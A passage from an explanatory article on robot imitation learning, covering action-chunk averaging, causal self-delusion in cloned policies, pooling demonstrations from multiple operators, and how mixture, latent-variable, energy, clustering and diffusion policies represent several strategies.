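Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. With two observations, the robot succeeded in 75% of trials when it carried out eight actions at a time and in 50% when it carried out two. With eight observations, two actions at a time worked better, succeeding in 90% of trials compared with 60% for eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the uncertainty ranges for the two best results (75% and 90%) overlap considerably. With twelve observations, the best result was again 75%.

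### Averaging overlapping chunks

A robot can also predict a new chunk at every step, before it has finished the last one. Several chunks then contain an action for the same moment, and the robot needs a way to combine them. *Temporal ensembling* takes a weighted average. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) writes the action at time *t* as

*a*ₜ = Σ *wᵢ a*(*t* | *t* − *i*) / Σ *wᵢ*,

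where *a*(*t* | *t* − *i*) is the action for time *t* that the policy predicted *i* steps earlier, and the designer sets the weights *wᵢ* by hand.

Averaging overlapping chunks can bring back mode averaging in a policy that had avoided it. Suppose three chunks each contain a steering value for the moment the vehicle must turn away from the obstacle, and each chunk drew its side independently. If two go left and one goes right, the average with equal weights is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3, or about −0.33. If every value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle, the vehicle crashes, although all three chunks were good plans. It passes safely only when all three agree, which happens with probability 0.28. As the number of chunks grows, the average approaches −0.2, the value that squared error would have produced.

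Unequal weights can prevent the crash. If one chunk has 80% of the weight, the average is at least 0.6 on that chunk's side, even when all the others go to the other side. But if that chunk is the newest, the vehicle may change sides as new chunks arrive, and if it is the oldest, the vehicle reacts late.

In practice, successive chunks are rarely independent. Once the vehicle has moved left, its position reflects this and later chunks mostly continue left, so averaging only smooths the movement. In *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026), blending old and new chunks of ordinary action predictions did not lower the average success rate in any of six comparisons, which covered two kinds of policy and three tasks. The largest change was a rise from 86.7% to 96.7%, with wide variation between runs. Zeng and colleagues nonetheless warn that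 averaging can be harmful when the predictions have several modes. The risk is greatest just before a choice, when the chunks can still disagree.

*Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) describes several other methods that keep successive chunks consistent without averaging finished plans. Bidirectional Decoding generates several candidate chunks and selects one that fits both the previous plan and the newest observation. The selected chunk stays within one mode if all the candidates do. Real-Time Chunking steers each new prediction towards the previous one while the policy is generating the new one. Adaptive Mean Flow starts each prediction from a noisy version of the previous plan. But Zeng and colleagues point out that every method that ties new actions to old ones reduces the policy's ability to react.

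### When the clone treats its own choices as evidence

Remembering past actions helped at the gates because the drivers differed only in which side they preferred. It can mislead a clone when the experts' choices depended on a fact about the world that the clone can't observe.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. The clone lacks this information, so it copies the overall proportions and opens each box half the time. Because every box opened in the demonstrations contained the prize, a model of those demonstrations predicts a prize with certainty once the clone has picked a box, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

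The error also affects later choices, as another of their examples shows. A gambling machine has five arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The clone starts by assigning each arm a 20% probability of being the best.

Suppose the clone pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A model that treats this pull as if the expert had made it multiplies the odds of arm 3 against each other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The loss then multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Overall the odds double, and the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. But the clone picked arm 3 without knowing anything about it, so only the loss is evidence, and the probability should fall to about 8%.

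Each further pull raises the odds again, even if it wins nothing, so the clone can get stuck on a bad arm. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 pulls in which the clone treated its own actions as evidence, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. In three runs without this mistake, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six runs only illustrate the effect, but the calculation explains it.

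Their remedy is to treat the clone's past actions as *interventions*, meaning choices imposed from outside the process that produced the demonstrations. The clone then updates its probabilities based on what its actions led to, but not on having chosen them. In the notation of causal inference, it draws its next action from *P*(*a*ₜ₊₁ | do(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ), *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), where *o* stands for observations and "do" marks interventions.

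Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* to train a clone that behaves this way. The clone acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done in its place. Training raises the probability of the expert's answer, but the clone's own action goes into the history. The clone chose that action without knowing the hidden fact, so the action carries no information about the fact, and the clone learns not to use the action as evidence.

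Recordings alone don't allow this kind of training. When the clone's action differs from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with the clone's action, but its expert may have known a different hidden fact. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve this. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described it as an open problem whose solution requires assumptions about what the experts knew. The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact, and it is small if they reveal most of it.

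Applied to the gates, the remedy could undo the benefit of memory. If the clone passes the first gate on the right but can't treat that choice as evidence of which kind of driver it is copying, the probability that it is copying a left-hand driver stays at 60%. If left-hand drivers would go left whatever had happened before, the clone again goes left 60% of the time at the next gate, and its overall success falls back to 28%. But a driver who prefers the left and has just passed a gate on the right would presumably stay on the right to save the cable. Counterfactual teaching would reveal this because it involves asking the driver at that point, whereas the recordings can't because no left-hand driver in them passed a gate on the right.

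## When does pooling several experts hurt, and when does it help?

The drivers at the obstacle are all equally good, and there are enough of them for the clone to learn their exact proportions. In real robot datasets, people differ in skill as well as strategy, and each may contribute only a few dozen demonstrations. Adding a person to such a dataset gives the clone more data and may introduce a second way of doing the task, but it also adds that person's mistakes.

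### One operator or six

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the two cases in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced robomimic. For each of several tasks, they recorded 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator and 300 by six people they had rated Better, Okay or Worse. They trained an ordinary clone, which receives only the current observation, and a clone with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier ones.

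These are the success rates for placing a square nut on a rod:

| Demonstrations | Number | Ordinary clone | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and Okay pairs | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and Worse pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

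The ordinary clone did much worse when trained on six operators than on one, even with 100 more demonstrations. Adding the Worse pair to the Better pair also lowered its success rate by 12 points. The same addition raised the success rate of the clone with memory by 7 points, so whether the same demonstrations help or hurt can depend on the model trained on them.

The gain may have come from the extra data rather than from variety, because adding the Worse pair also doubled the amount of data. When the total is held at 200 demonstrations, the single experienced operator still gives the best result. The advantage of one operator can be much larger than it is here. In a task where two robot arms hand over a hammer, the clone with memory, working from camera images, succeeded 72.0% of the time when it learned from one person and 42.0% when it learned from six.

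The clone with memory was also the only one that predicted a mixture of Gaussians by default. When Mandlekar and colleagues made it predict a single action instead, its performance fell on the six-person datasets, in one case by 58% of its previous level. We would expect this if averaging different actions caused some of the trouble.

However, the experiment can't separate the effects of strategy and skill, because the operators differed in both and no comparison holds either fixed. Mandlekar and colleagues think the lower scores with six people most likely come from both poor demonstrations and multimodal ones.

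### Adding a second person to a working clone

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, came closer to separating the two. They cloned one proficient operator, added a batch of demonstrations from one other source, and retrained. They added 50 demonstrations to an initial 50 in the square-nut task, and 5 to an initial 25 in a task where the robot opens a drawer and puts a hammer inside.

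The table gives the success rates with all the added demonstrations and after a filter removed some of them. The two tasks had different operators.

| Source of added demonstrations | Square nut | Square nut, filtered | Hammer | Hammer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | | 24.7% | |
| Operator 1 | 54.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 39.7% |
| Operator 2 | 40.3% | 42.0% | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| Operator 3 | 37.3% | 42.7% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
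| Operator 4 | 27.3% | 37.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In the square-nut task, Operators 1 and 2 are the two operators rated Better in robomimic, and Gandhi and colleagues identify Operator 1 as the source of the original demonstrations. More data from Operator 1 raised success by 15.6 points, while the same amount from Operator 2 raised it by only 1.6. The two have the same skill rating, so much of the gap may come from style. But the rating has only three levels and could miss a difference in skill, and each figure is an average of three training runs.

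Even a small amount of conflicting data can sharply reduce a clone's success. In the hammer task, five demonstrations from Operator 4, a sixth of the total, cut success from 24.7% to 4.0%. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the clone follows the original operator for most of the task but copies the new one in a few situations, and that this combination fails.

These clones were trained with squared error to predict a single action, so averaging could also have caused the drop. Gandhi and colleagues tried two other kinds of model on the hammer task. With Operator 3's demonstrations added, a recurrent network went from 43.3% to 48.0% and a mixture density network from 11.3% to 12.0%, so neither dropped as the simpler clone had. With Operator 4's, they fell to 8.7% and 6.7%. A better model can therefore remove some conflicts between demonstrators, but neither of these removed the conflict with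 Operator 4.

### Asking everyone to use the same strategy

The most direct remedy is to choose a strategy before recording and ask everyone to follow it. Gandhi and colleagues built an interface for this, which first shows a new demonstrator five runs in the original operator's style. During the demonstration, an indicator turns green or red depending on whether each action is compatible with that style. If more than 5% of the actions are fully incompatible, the system rejects the demonstration and shows the person the three worst stretches, each beside a similar moment from the original data.

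They tested it on a real robot arm that had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator always tilted the pan forwards, but some new demonstrators used a different strategy and tilted it sideways. The clone of the original operator succeeded 60% of the time. Adding five unguided demonstrations from a new person lowered this to 30% on average, and adding five guided ones raised it to 85%. In one failed run, the clone moved the pan both sideways and forwards.

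Only four people took part, and all gave their unguided demonstrations first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In a simulated task with a round nut, the researchers avoided this problem by randomly assigning 16 people to give either guided or unguided demonstrations. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller. Success was 13.3% before anyone added data, 9.6% after unguided demonstrations and 15.7% after guided ones.

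The drawback is that the first operator's habits become the standard for everyone. Gandhi and colleagues accept that the method is unsuitable when people have real preferences about how to do a task, such as whether to pour the milk or the cereal first.

### Filtering demonstrations afterwards

The interface relies on a compatibility score, which can also filter demonstrations that already exist. Five networks learn from the original operator. If their predictions for a situation differ a lot, the situation is *novel* and the score is 1, because any new information is welcome there. Otherwise the score depends on the squared distance *e* between the new action and the one that the networks predict:

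score = 1 − min(*e*/λ, 1).

The threshold λ was 0.4 in the square-nut task.

Suppose we train the networks on the drivers who go left at the obstacle. All five predict −1, so the situation isn't novel. A driver who goes right has *e* = (1 − (−1))² = 4, which is ten times the threshold, and gets a score of 0. The filter rejects this driver just as it would reject one who made a mistake, although the right side is as safe as the left.

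Gandhi and colleagues write that filtering made performance at least as good as the original clone's. This is roughly true of the square nut but not of the hammer, where the clone still reached only 12.0% with Operator 3's demonstrations and 4.0% with Operator 4's, well below the original 24.7%. The filter also helped with the square nut demonstrations from Operator 1, who was the original operator, so it was probably removing mistakes there.

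More recent filters use other signs of quality. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, cite two from 2025. Chen and colleagues use the robot's own experience of attempting the task, while Hejna and colleagues estimate mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The robot's experience has an advantage in principle, because it shows which attempts worked. A filter that only favours predictable actions can't detect this from the recordings. At the obstacle, it would score highest by removing the recordings of every driver who goes right, since the remaining actions would then be perfectly predictable. The 2026 tests in *Good in Bad* found the same weakness in several methods.

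### Evening out speed but not path

Two demonstrators can also follow the same path at different speeds. If the policy predicts chunks of a fixed length, a chunk from the fast demonstrator may cover a whole movement, while one from the slow demonstrator covers only its first part. The training data then contains two different targets for the same situation, even though both demonstrators followed the same path.

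Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tried removing this difference. They first trained a network to predict, from the camera images, how far the robot's hand usually moves during a chunk. For each example, they then took a longer or shorter stretch of the recording in which the hand moved the predicted distance, and converted that stretch to the standard chunk length without changing the path through space.

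This method deliberately averages speeds by training the network that predicts them with squared error. Averaging is usually safe here because a speed between two workable speeds is likely to work too. Shi and colleagues note an exception for tasks such as table tennis, where the speed of the movement is part of the skill.

A real two-armed robot trained with the method was scored on pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table, with partial credit for completing parts of a task. Evening out the speeds raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times more general robot data before training on these tasks. The gain was larger when data was scarce. With 15 demonstrations of making a sandwich, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.52.

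Shi and colleagues argue that differences in path are useful strategies that should stay in the data. Their main experiments don't test this, because they never remove these differences. They also don't compare one operator with several, so we can't tell how much of the variation in speed came from pooling people. Speed reflects both style and skill, since a slow operator may be careful or unsure.

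Averaging experts' paths is riskier than averaging their speeds. *On Combining Expert Demonstrations in Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* proposes a geometric average of several experts' trajectories, because simply pooling them causes problems when they are multimodal. This average suits experts who take roughly the same route, but not drivers who pass an obstacle on different sides.

### Giving some demonstrations more weight

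A designer can reduce a demonstration's influence without deleting it by multiplying its part of the loss by a weight between 0 and 1. Sagheb and Losey describe several methods this way.

ILEED, which Beliaev and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets the weight to an estimate of how expert the demonstrator is in that situation. It rates demonstrators as more expert when their actions are more consistent. This can help when people share a strategy but differ in skill. But two drivers who consistently choose opposite sides would both be rated expert, so both would keep their full weight and the conflict would remain.

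BCND (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2020) weights each demonstrated action by the probability that the previous version of the clone gave it. Suppose the clone at the obstacle starts at 60/40 in favour of going left. The first round of weighting multiplies the odds of going left by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which gives about 69/31, the same as a temperature of 0.5. Each further round multiplies the odds by another 1.5, and after ten rounds the clone goes left about 99% of the time. Repeated weighting removes a less common strategy in the same way that it can remove uncommon mistakes.

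### Relabelling nearby actions

All these methods learn only from actions that someone took. Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, also considers actions that the person might have meant to take. It is designed for people who share an intention but carry it out imperfectly.

For each recorded action, Counter-BC draws a set of alternatives within a chosen radius. The clone can satisfy an example by choosing any action in its set, so it can settle on a simple rule that passes close to all the examples without copying any of them exactly. With a list of possible actions, the loss for one example is

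*H* − log *Z*,

where *Z* is the total probability that the clone gives to the set, and *H* is the entropy (a measure of spread) of its choices within the set. The loss is lowest when the clone confidently picks one action inside the set. With a radius of zero, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

Sagheb and Losey recruited 20 people to teach a robot arm to hit an air hockey puck. They pooled everyone's demonstrations and trained clones on samples of different sizes. Across 50 rounds of training and testing, Counter-BC averaged more hits than ordinary cloning and two weighting methods. On robomimic's six-person data for moving a can, its success rate was 21% higher, in relative terms, than ordinary cloning's. Skill and style varied together in both datasets. The comparison also put weighting by expertise at a disadvantage, because the researchers did not provide that method with the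 identity of each demonstrator.

Sagheb and Losey warn that Counter-BC would probably learn to pass an obstacle on one side only, because it penalises variety. They don't report a test of this, and judging by the formula, the result probably depends on the distance between the strategies. With a radius of 0.4, the alternatives for the drivers at −1 and +1 don't overlap. A clone that always goes left would give the right-hand sets a probability of zero, which would make the loss infinite. The lowest loss comes from giving 60% of the probability to one action on the left and 40% to one on the right. A clone with a single Gaussian output, like those in Sagheb and Losey's experiments, can't do this and would still aim between the two.

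The result is worse when the obstacle is narrower and drivers pass it at −0.3 and +0.3. The sets now overlap around zero, so driving straight ahead is consistent with every driver's example and has the lowest possible loss. The method treats the two strategies as noisy versions of one, so the clone crashes into the obstacle.

### How a clone can outperform its expert

The clean-up effect, described in the 1990s, is the opposite case, in which the clone performs better than the person it copied. Bratko reports that researchers occasionally saw it in every kind of task they had tried, including flying, operating cranes and balancing poles. He also warns that they could not reliably get a good clone from a given set of recordings, and that clones often performed badly when the task changed.

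Averaging several recordings can reduce random errors. Suppose an expert always intends the same action in a certain situation but misses it by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the average of nine recordings has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1, so it is usually closer to the intended action than a single recording. Averaging does not remove an error that the expert makes every time.

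Pooling demonstrations from several people lets the clone average over more errors and reduces the influence of any one person's habits. This works only if they all intend roughly the same action, unlike the drivers at the obstacle.

Better performance also doesn't mean the clone has learned what the expert was trying to do. Bratko describes a heavily simplified clone of the student who balanced a pole on a cart. The clone balanced the pole well, but it changed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student did.

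### Voting by lowering the temperature

Actions chosen from a list, such as chess moves, have no average. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on records of chess games. The model could sometimes play better than every player in its data, which they call *transcendence*. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible and tested the explanation in experiments.

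Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the right move in 70% of positions, there is only one wrong move in each position, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of positions, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

A clone that has learned the players' proportions can sample from them or always take the most popular move:

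| Players who are right | Share of positions | Clone is right at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.5 | As *T* approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 44.1% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| One | 18.9% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All positions** | 100% | **70.0%** | **73.4%** | **78.4%** |

At a temperature of 1, the clone only matches the average player, so it can't beat the best player if every player contributes equally in every position. Lowering the temperature helps when the most popular move is right more often than the best player is. The gain adds up over a game. If errors are also independent from move to move, the chance of ten right moves in a row rises from about 3% to about 9%.

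The 78.4% figure applies if a player who gets a position wrong makes the same mistake every time it comes up. If each player instead errs at random, choosing the right move 70% of the time in every position, then with enough data that move gets 70% of the probability and the most popular move is always right. This would be true even with only one player, so it is a version of the clean-up effect.

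Voting doesn't help when players make the same mistakes. If all three players have the same blind spots, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each player alone. Voting hurts when each player is usually wrong. With two possible moves and players who are right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only 35% of positions. A vote can also do worse than its strongest player. If one player is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 82% of the time, so copying the strong player alone would be better.

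Having more possible moves can make it easier for a vote to pick the right one, because the errors may scatter. If 30% of players choose the right move and 10% choose each of seven wrong ones, the right move wins even though most players are wrong.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea beyond chess. They name three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. They study these using simulated experts, each with their own areas of knowledge, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help the model surpass its sources.

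Selection can help even without a low temperature. Suppose one player specialises in openings and another in endings, and each chooses the right move 90% of the time in their own speciality and 50% of the time in the other's. Each averages 70% over the two areas. If the specialist supplies 90% of the recordings in each area, the pooled clone is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. It does better than either player's average because each player supplies most of the recordings in the area where they are stronger.

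### Why a vote doesn't improve two good plans

In the chess example, voting helps because the correct move is usually more popular than the wrong one. At the obstacle, going left is more popular than going right but no safer, so voting discards one of the strategies without any benefit.

A majority vote can still help when a clone has to be consistent. At the three gates, it helped because always going left kept the cable from snagging. This worked because the drivers' majority choices happened to form a complete plan, which they may not do in other tasks.

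Suppose the vehicle must bring back a parcel, and each of three gates has a parcel on its right-hand side. Three drivers each collect a parcel at a different gate and pass the other two gates on the left, so all three succeed. At every gate, two of the three drivers go left.

A memoryless clone that can't tell whether it already has a parcel goes right with probability 1/3 at each of the three gates, so it collects at least one parcel in 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of runs. Lowering the temperature until it always takes the most popular action makes it go left three times and collect nothing, even though none of the drivers made a mistake.

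If the clone can observe whether it has a parcel, the vote no longer does harm. A clone that reaches the third gate without one has only the third driver to copy, so it goes right.

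## How do robot policies represent more than one strategy?

At the obstacle, a clone can store the drivers' proportions as two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. A robot has far more possible actions. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy that controls two arms with 14 joint settings and predicts 100 steps at a time, or 1,400 numbers per chunk. Even with only ten settings per joint, a single step would have 100 trillion possible actions, too many for a policy to list and give each a probability. Robotics researchers have therefore looked for ways to represent several strategies without listing every action.

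### Several bell curves

Bishop's mixture density network, which outputs several weighted Gaussians, needs little change to work on a robot. Mandlekar and colleagues used this kind of output for the recurrent policy they cloned from the robomimic data. Later papers call that policy LSTM-GMM, after its recurrent network (LSTM) and Gaussian mixture model (GMM).

A mixture policy can keep two strategies separate by giving each its own bell curve, but training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose some drivers go left and others go right, and two equally weighted curves, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, start with their centres at −0.5 and +3. For a driver who goes right (+1), the density of the first curve is 33 times that of the second. Training adjusts each curve according to its share of the density, so the first curve starts to stretch over both groups of drivers while the second barely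 moves. The imbalance can be far greater when each action consists of hundreds of numbers, because the distances add up. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes mixture outputs as sensitive to their settings and prone to mode collapse.

Mixture outputs can also fail for reasons unrelated to strategy. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained policies to push a block into a target zone with a simulated robot arm. The mixture policy succeeded in every run when it received object positions as numbers, but in only 10% of runs when it received camera images. A squared-error policy succeeded in 87% of runs with the same images.

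### A hidden style variable

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses internally but that isn't in the recordings. If it represented the side a driver chose, a network with a single output could imitate both groups of drivers by giving a different output for each value of the variable.

ACT has a latent variable *z*, made up of 32 numbers, and two networks. During training, the *encoder* reads the demonstrated chunk and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a Gaussian for each of the 32 numbers. The program draws *z* from these Gaussians. The *decoder* receives *z*, the camera images and the joint positions, and tries to reproduce the chunk. The loss is

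mean of |*aᵢ* − *âᵢ*| + β Σ KL(*q*(*z_d*) ‖ *N*(0, 1)),

where *aᵢ* and *âᵢ* are the demonstrated and reproduced values, and *q*(*z_d*) is the encoder's Gaussian for latent number *d*. The second term penalises the encoder for moving its Gaussians away from a standard bell curve, which limits how much *z* can reveal about the chunk. Without this penalty, the decoder could come to depend on details that it won't have when the robot acts.

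When the robot acts, there is no demonstrated chunk to encode, so ACT discards the encoder and sets *z* to zero, the centre of the standard bell curve. As a result, it always produces the same chunk for a given observation.

At the obstacle, *z* could encode which side the driver chose, which would reduce the average absolute error from 0.80 to zero. But identifying the side in a 60/40 split takes at least 0.67 units of KL divergence on average, and the original training command sets β to 10 (Kang, 2026, *The Latent That Never Was*). The penalty would be at least 6.7, while the error would fall by only 0.8, so the total loss is lower when *z* is uninformative. The decoder then outputs the median, which is left.

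If β were 0.1, the saving would easily outweigh the penalty, and *z* could encode which side to take. The decoder might go left whenever *z* is below 0.25 and right otherwise. About 60% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.25, so drawing *z* at random from that curve would reproduce the drivers' proportions. But ACT sets *z* to zero, so it would still go left every time.

ACT therefore trains like a generative policy but produces only one output for each observation when it runs. Its creators wanted the latent variable to absorb the variation in human demonstrations, and they considered it essential for precise tasks. Kang recounts that removing the encoder in their experiment cut average success on human demonstrations from 35.3% to 2%, but Kang's re-run did not reproduce the drop. One person recorded the demonstrations, so even the original result provides little evidence about pooling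 demonstrations from people with different strategies.

### A landscape of energies

In Implicit Behavioral Cloning, the network scores proposed actions instead of outputting one. It takes an observation *o* and a proposed action *a*, and outputs a number, *E*(*o*, *a*), called the *energy*, which should be low for actions like the expert's. The robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy.

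We can picture the energies as a landscape over all possible actions. The drivers' actions at the obstacle produce two valleys, at −1 and +1, with a ridge between them. The designer doesn't have to specify the number of valleys in advance.

To train the network, the program compares each recorded action with randomly chosen *counter-examples*, *ã₁* to *ã_n*. The loss is

−log [*e*^(−*E*(*o*, *a*)) / (*e*^(−*E*(*o*, *a*)) + Σ *e*^(−*E*(*o*, *ãⱼ*)))].

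Suppose a driver went left and the counter-examples are 0 and 0.5. If all three actions have the same energy, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. Raising the energy of both counter-examples by 3 increases the fraction to 0.91 and cuts the loss to about 0.10.

Some counter-examples land near +1 and raise the energy there, but the recordings of drivers who went right lower it again. At the optimum, the energy for going left is lower than the energy for going right by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Always choosing the lowest-energy action would therefore send the vehicle left every time, whereas drawing actions with probability proportional to *e*^(−*E*) would keep the 60/40 split.

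The search takes time because the network must score many candidate actions before the robot can move. Florence and colleagues tried methods that test random candidates, as well as *Langevin sampling*, which moves downhill with small random nudges. Training can also be unstable, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the counter-examples, since these give only a rough estimate of how much probability lies elsewhere in the landscape.

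Florence and colleagues attributed their results partly to multiple modes and partly to an energy model's ability to switch abruptly from one action to another as the situation changes. An ordinary network tends to pass through the values in between. They tested this with a simulated particle that had to visit one goal and then switch to a second, with only one correct action in each situation. The energy policy reached 95% success when the particle moved in up to 16 dimensions, but the squared-error policy did so only in up to eight.

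### Cluster first, correct afterwards

The Behavior Transformer of Shafiullah and colleagues represents each action as the nearest cluster centre plus a small offset. The centres are found before training by *k-means*, a standard clustering method that sorts all the recorded actions into *k* groups. If the centres are −1 (left) and +1 (right), a steering action of −1.1 belongs to the left cluster and has an offset of −0.1.

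The network reads the last few observations and outputs a probability and an offset for each cluster. To act, the policy draws a cluster according to the probabilities and adds that cluster's offset to its centre.

The policy learns the offsets by minimising squared error, but each recorded action trains only the offset of its own cluster. The driver at −1.1, for example, has no effect on the right-hand offset. Squared error therefore averages only drivers who went the same way, which is mostly harmless. Clustering whole actions also avoids the enormous list of combinations that dividing up each joint separately would produce.

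For the cluster probabilities, Shafiullah and colleagues used *focal loss*, a variant of cross-entropy:

−(1 − *p*)^γ log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct cluster. The extra factor reduces the weight of examples that the network already predicts confidently. It also changes the proportions that the clone learns. With γ at 2, for example, the loss at the obstacle is lowest when the clone goes left about 54% of the time, not 60%. Focal loss makes a rare strategy somewhat more common in the clone than in the data.

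Shafiullah and colleagues tested the Behavior Transformer on a problem much like our obstacle example. They recorded 200 demonstrations of a simulated point moving around a block, some passing on the left and some on the right. The clone trained with squared error output the value in the middle, while the Behavior Transformer reproduced both routes.

### Diffusion Policy

Diffusion models became well known for generating images. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image appears. Chi and colleagues used the same process to produce action chunks.

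Training repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a recorded observation *o* and the chunk of actions *a* that followed it.
2. It picks a noise level *k* at random, draws random noise ε, and adds it to every number in the chunk. The noisy chunk is *x* = *a* + σₖε, where σₖ sets the amount of noise.
3. The network receives the noisy chunk, the noise level and the observation, and predicts the noise, ε_θ(*o*, *x*, *k*).
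4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(*o*, *x*, *k*)‖².

The network sees some chunks with hardly any noise and others that are almost pure noise, so it learns to clean up both.

When the robot acts, the policy draws a chunk of pure noise and refines it over *K* rounds. Each round applies

*x*ₖ₋₁ = α(*x*ₖ − γ ε_θ(*o*, *x*ₖ, *k*) + fresh noise).

In each round, the policy subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and rescales the result slightly. A fixed schedule sets α, γ (a step size here) and the amount of fresh noise for each round. The observation stays the same from round to round, so the policy processes the camera images only once.

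The robot carries out only the first part of the finished chunk, then takes a new observation, draws new noise and produces another chunk. In the original design, the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes eight, according to *diffusion policy* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions worked best on most of their tasks. Because the policy refines all the actions in a chunk together, they can all follow the same strategy.

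Sampling is slow because each chunk requires many passes through the network. On their real robots, Chi and colleagues used a faster sampling method called DDIM, which let them train with 100 noise levels but generate each chunk in only ten denoising rounds. This took 0.1 seconds per chunk on an ordinary graphics card.

Diffusion is closely related to the energy method because the predicted noise gives the slope of an energy landscape like the one in Implicit Behavioral Cloning. The network can learn this slope without computing the total probability of all other actions, so training requires no counter-examples. Chi and colleagues think this is why their method trained more reliably.

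### Why squared error no longer gives the average

When the network output a single steering value, training with squared error produced the average, −0.2. Diffusion Policy is also trained with squared error, but it can go left or right because its network receives the noisy action as an input. The network therefore averages only over the recorded actions that could have produced that noisy action.

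Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and the noisy steering value is 2. If the driver went left (−1), the noise must have been +3, and if the driver went right (+1), it must have been +1. Both are plausible with so much noise. Given the 60/40 split between left and right, the probability is 54% that the driver went left and 46% that the driver went right, so the average original action is −0.08. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting this average, because subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy value gives the average action.

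Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noisy value is 0.39. If the driver went left, the noise must have been 1.39, nearly three standard deviations, so the driver went right with 94% probability. The average of the two actions, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.88. The two groups of drivers still share one network and one loss, but at this noise level they hardly ever share an input.

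The next table follows three starting values as the noise level falls. Each round halves the noise by moving the value halfway towards the average that a perfectly trained network would predict, and the last round moves it all the way. For simplicity, the table leaves out the fresh noise.

| Noise level | First start | Second start | Third start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −1.16 |
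| 1 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.13 | −0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | −0.37 | −0.89 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the early rounds, all three values move towards the middle, because the network is still averaging over both sides. Once the noise is low enough to tell the sides apart, each value moves to whichever side is now more likely. The value that starts at 0.40, slightly to the right of the obstacle, ends on the left because more drivers went that way.

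If the rounds are small enough and there is enough starting noise, the lowest 60% of starting values end on the left and the highest 40% on the right, so the clone reproduces the drivers' proportions. All the randomness here comes from the starting noise. In the full procedure, the fresh noise can also move a chunk from one side to the other, mainly in the early rounds.

This calculation assumes a perfect network. Chi and colleagues note that minimising the squared error in predicting the noise also minimises a bound on the KL divergence from data to model. Training therefore penalises a model for dropping a strategy, as ordinary maximum likelihood does. Later researchers tested whether trained networks keep all the strategies in practice.

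### Flow matching

Flow matching also turns random noise into an action, but it uses a simpler path. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, describe the version that many robot policies use. Training draws a recorded action *a*, random noise *z* and a time *t* between 0 and 1, and mixes the first two:

*x*ₜ = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z*.

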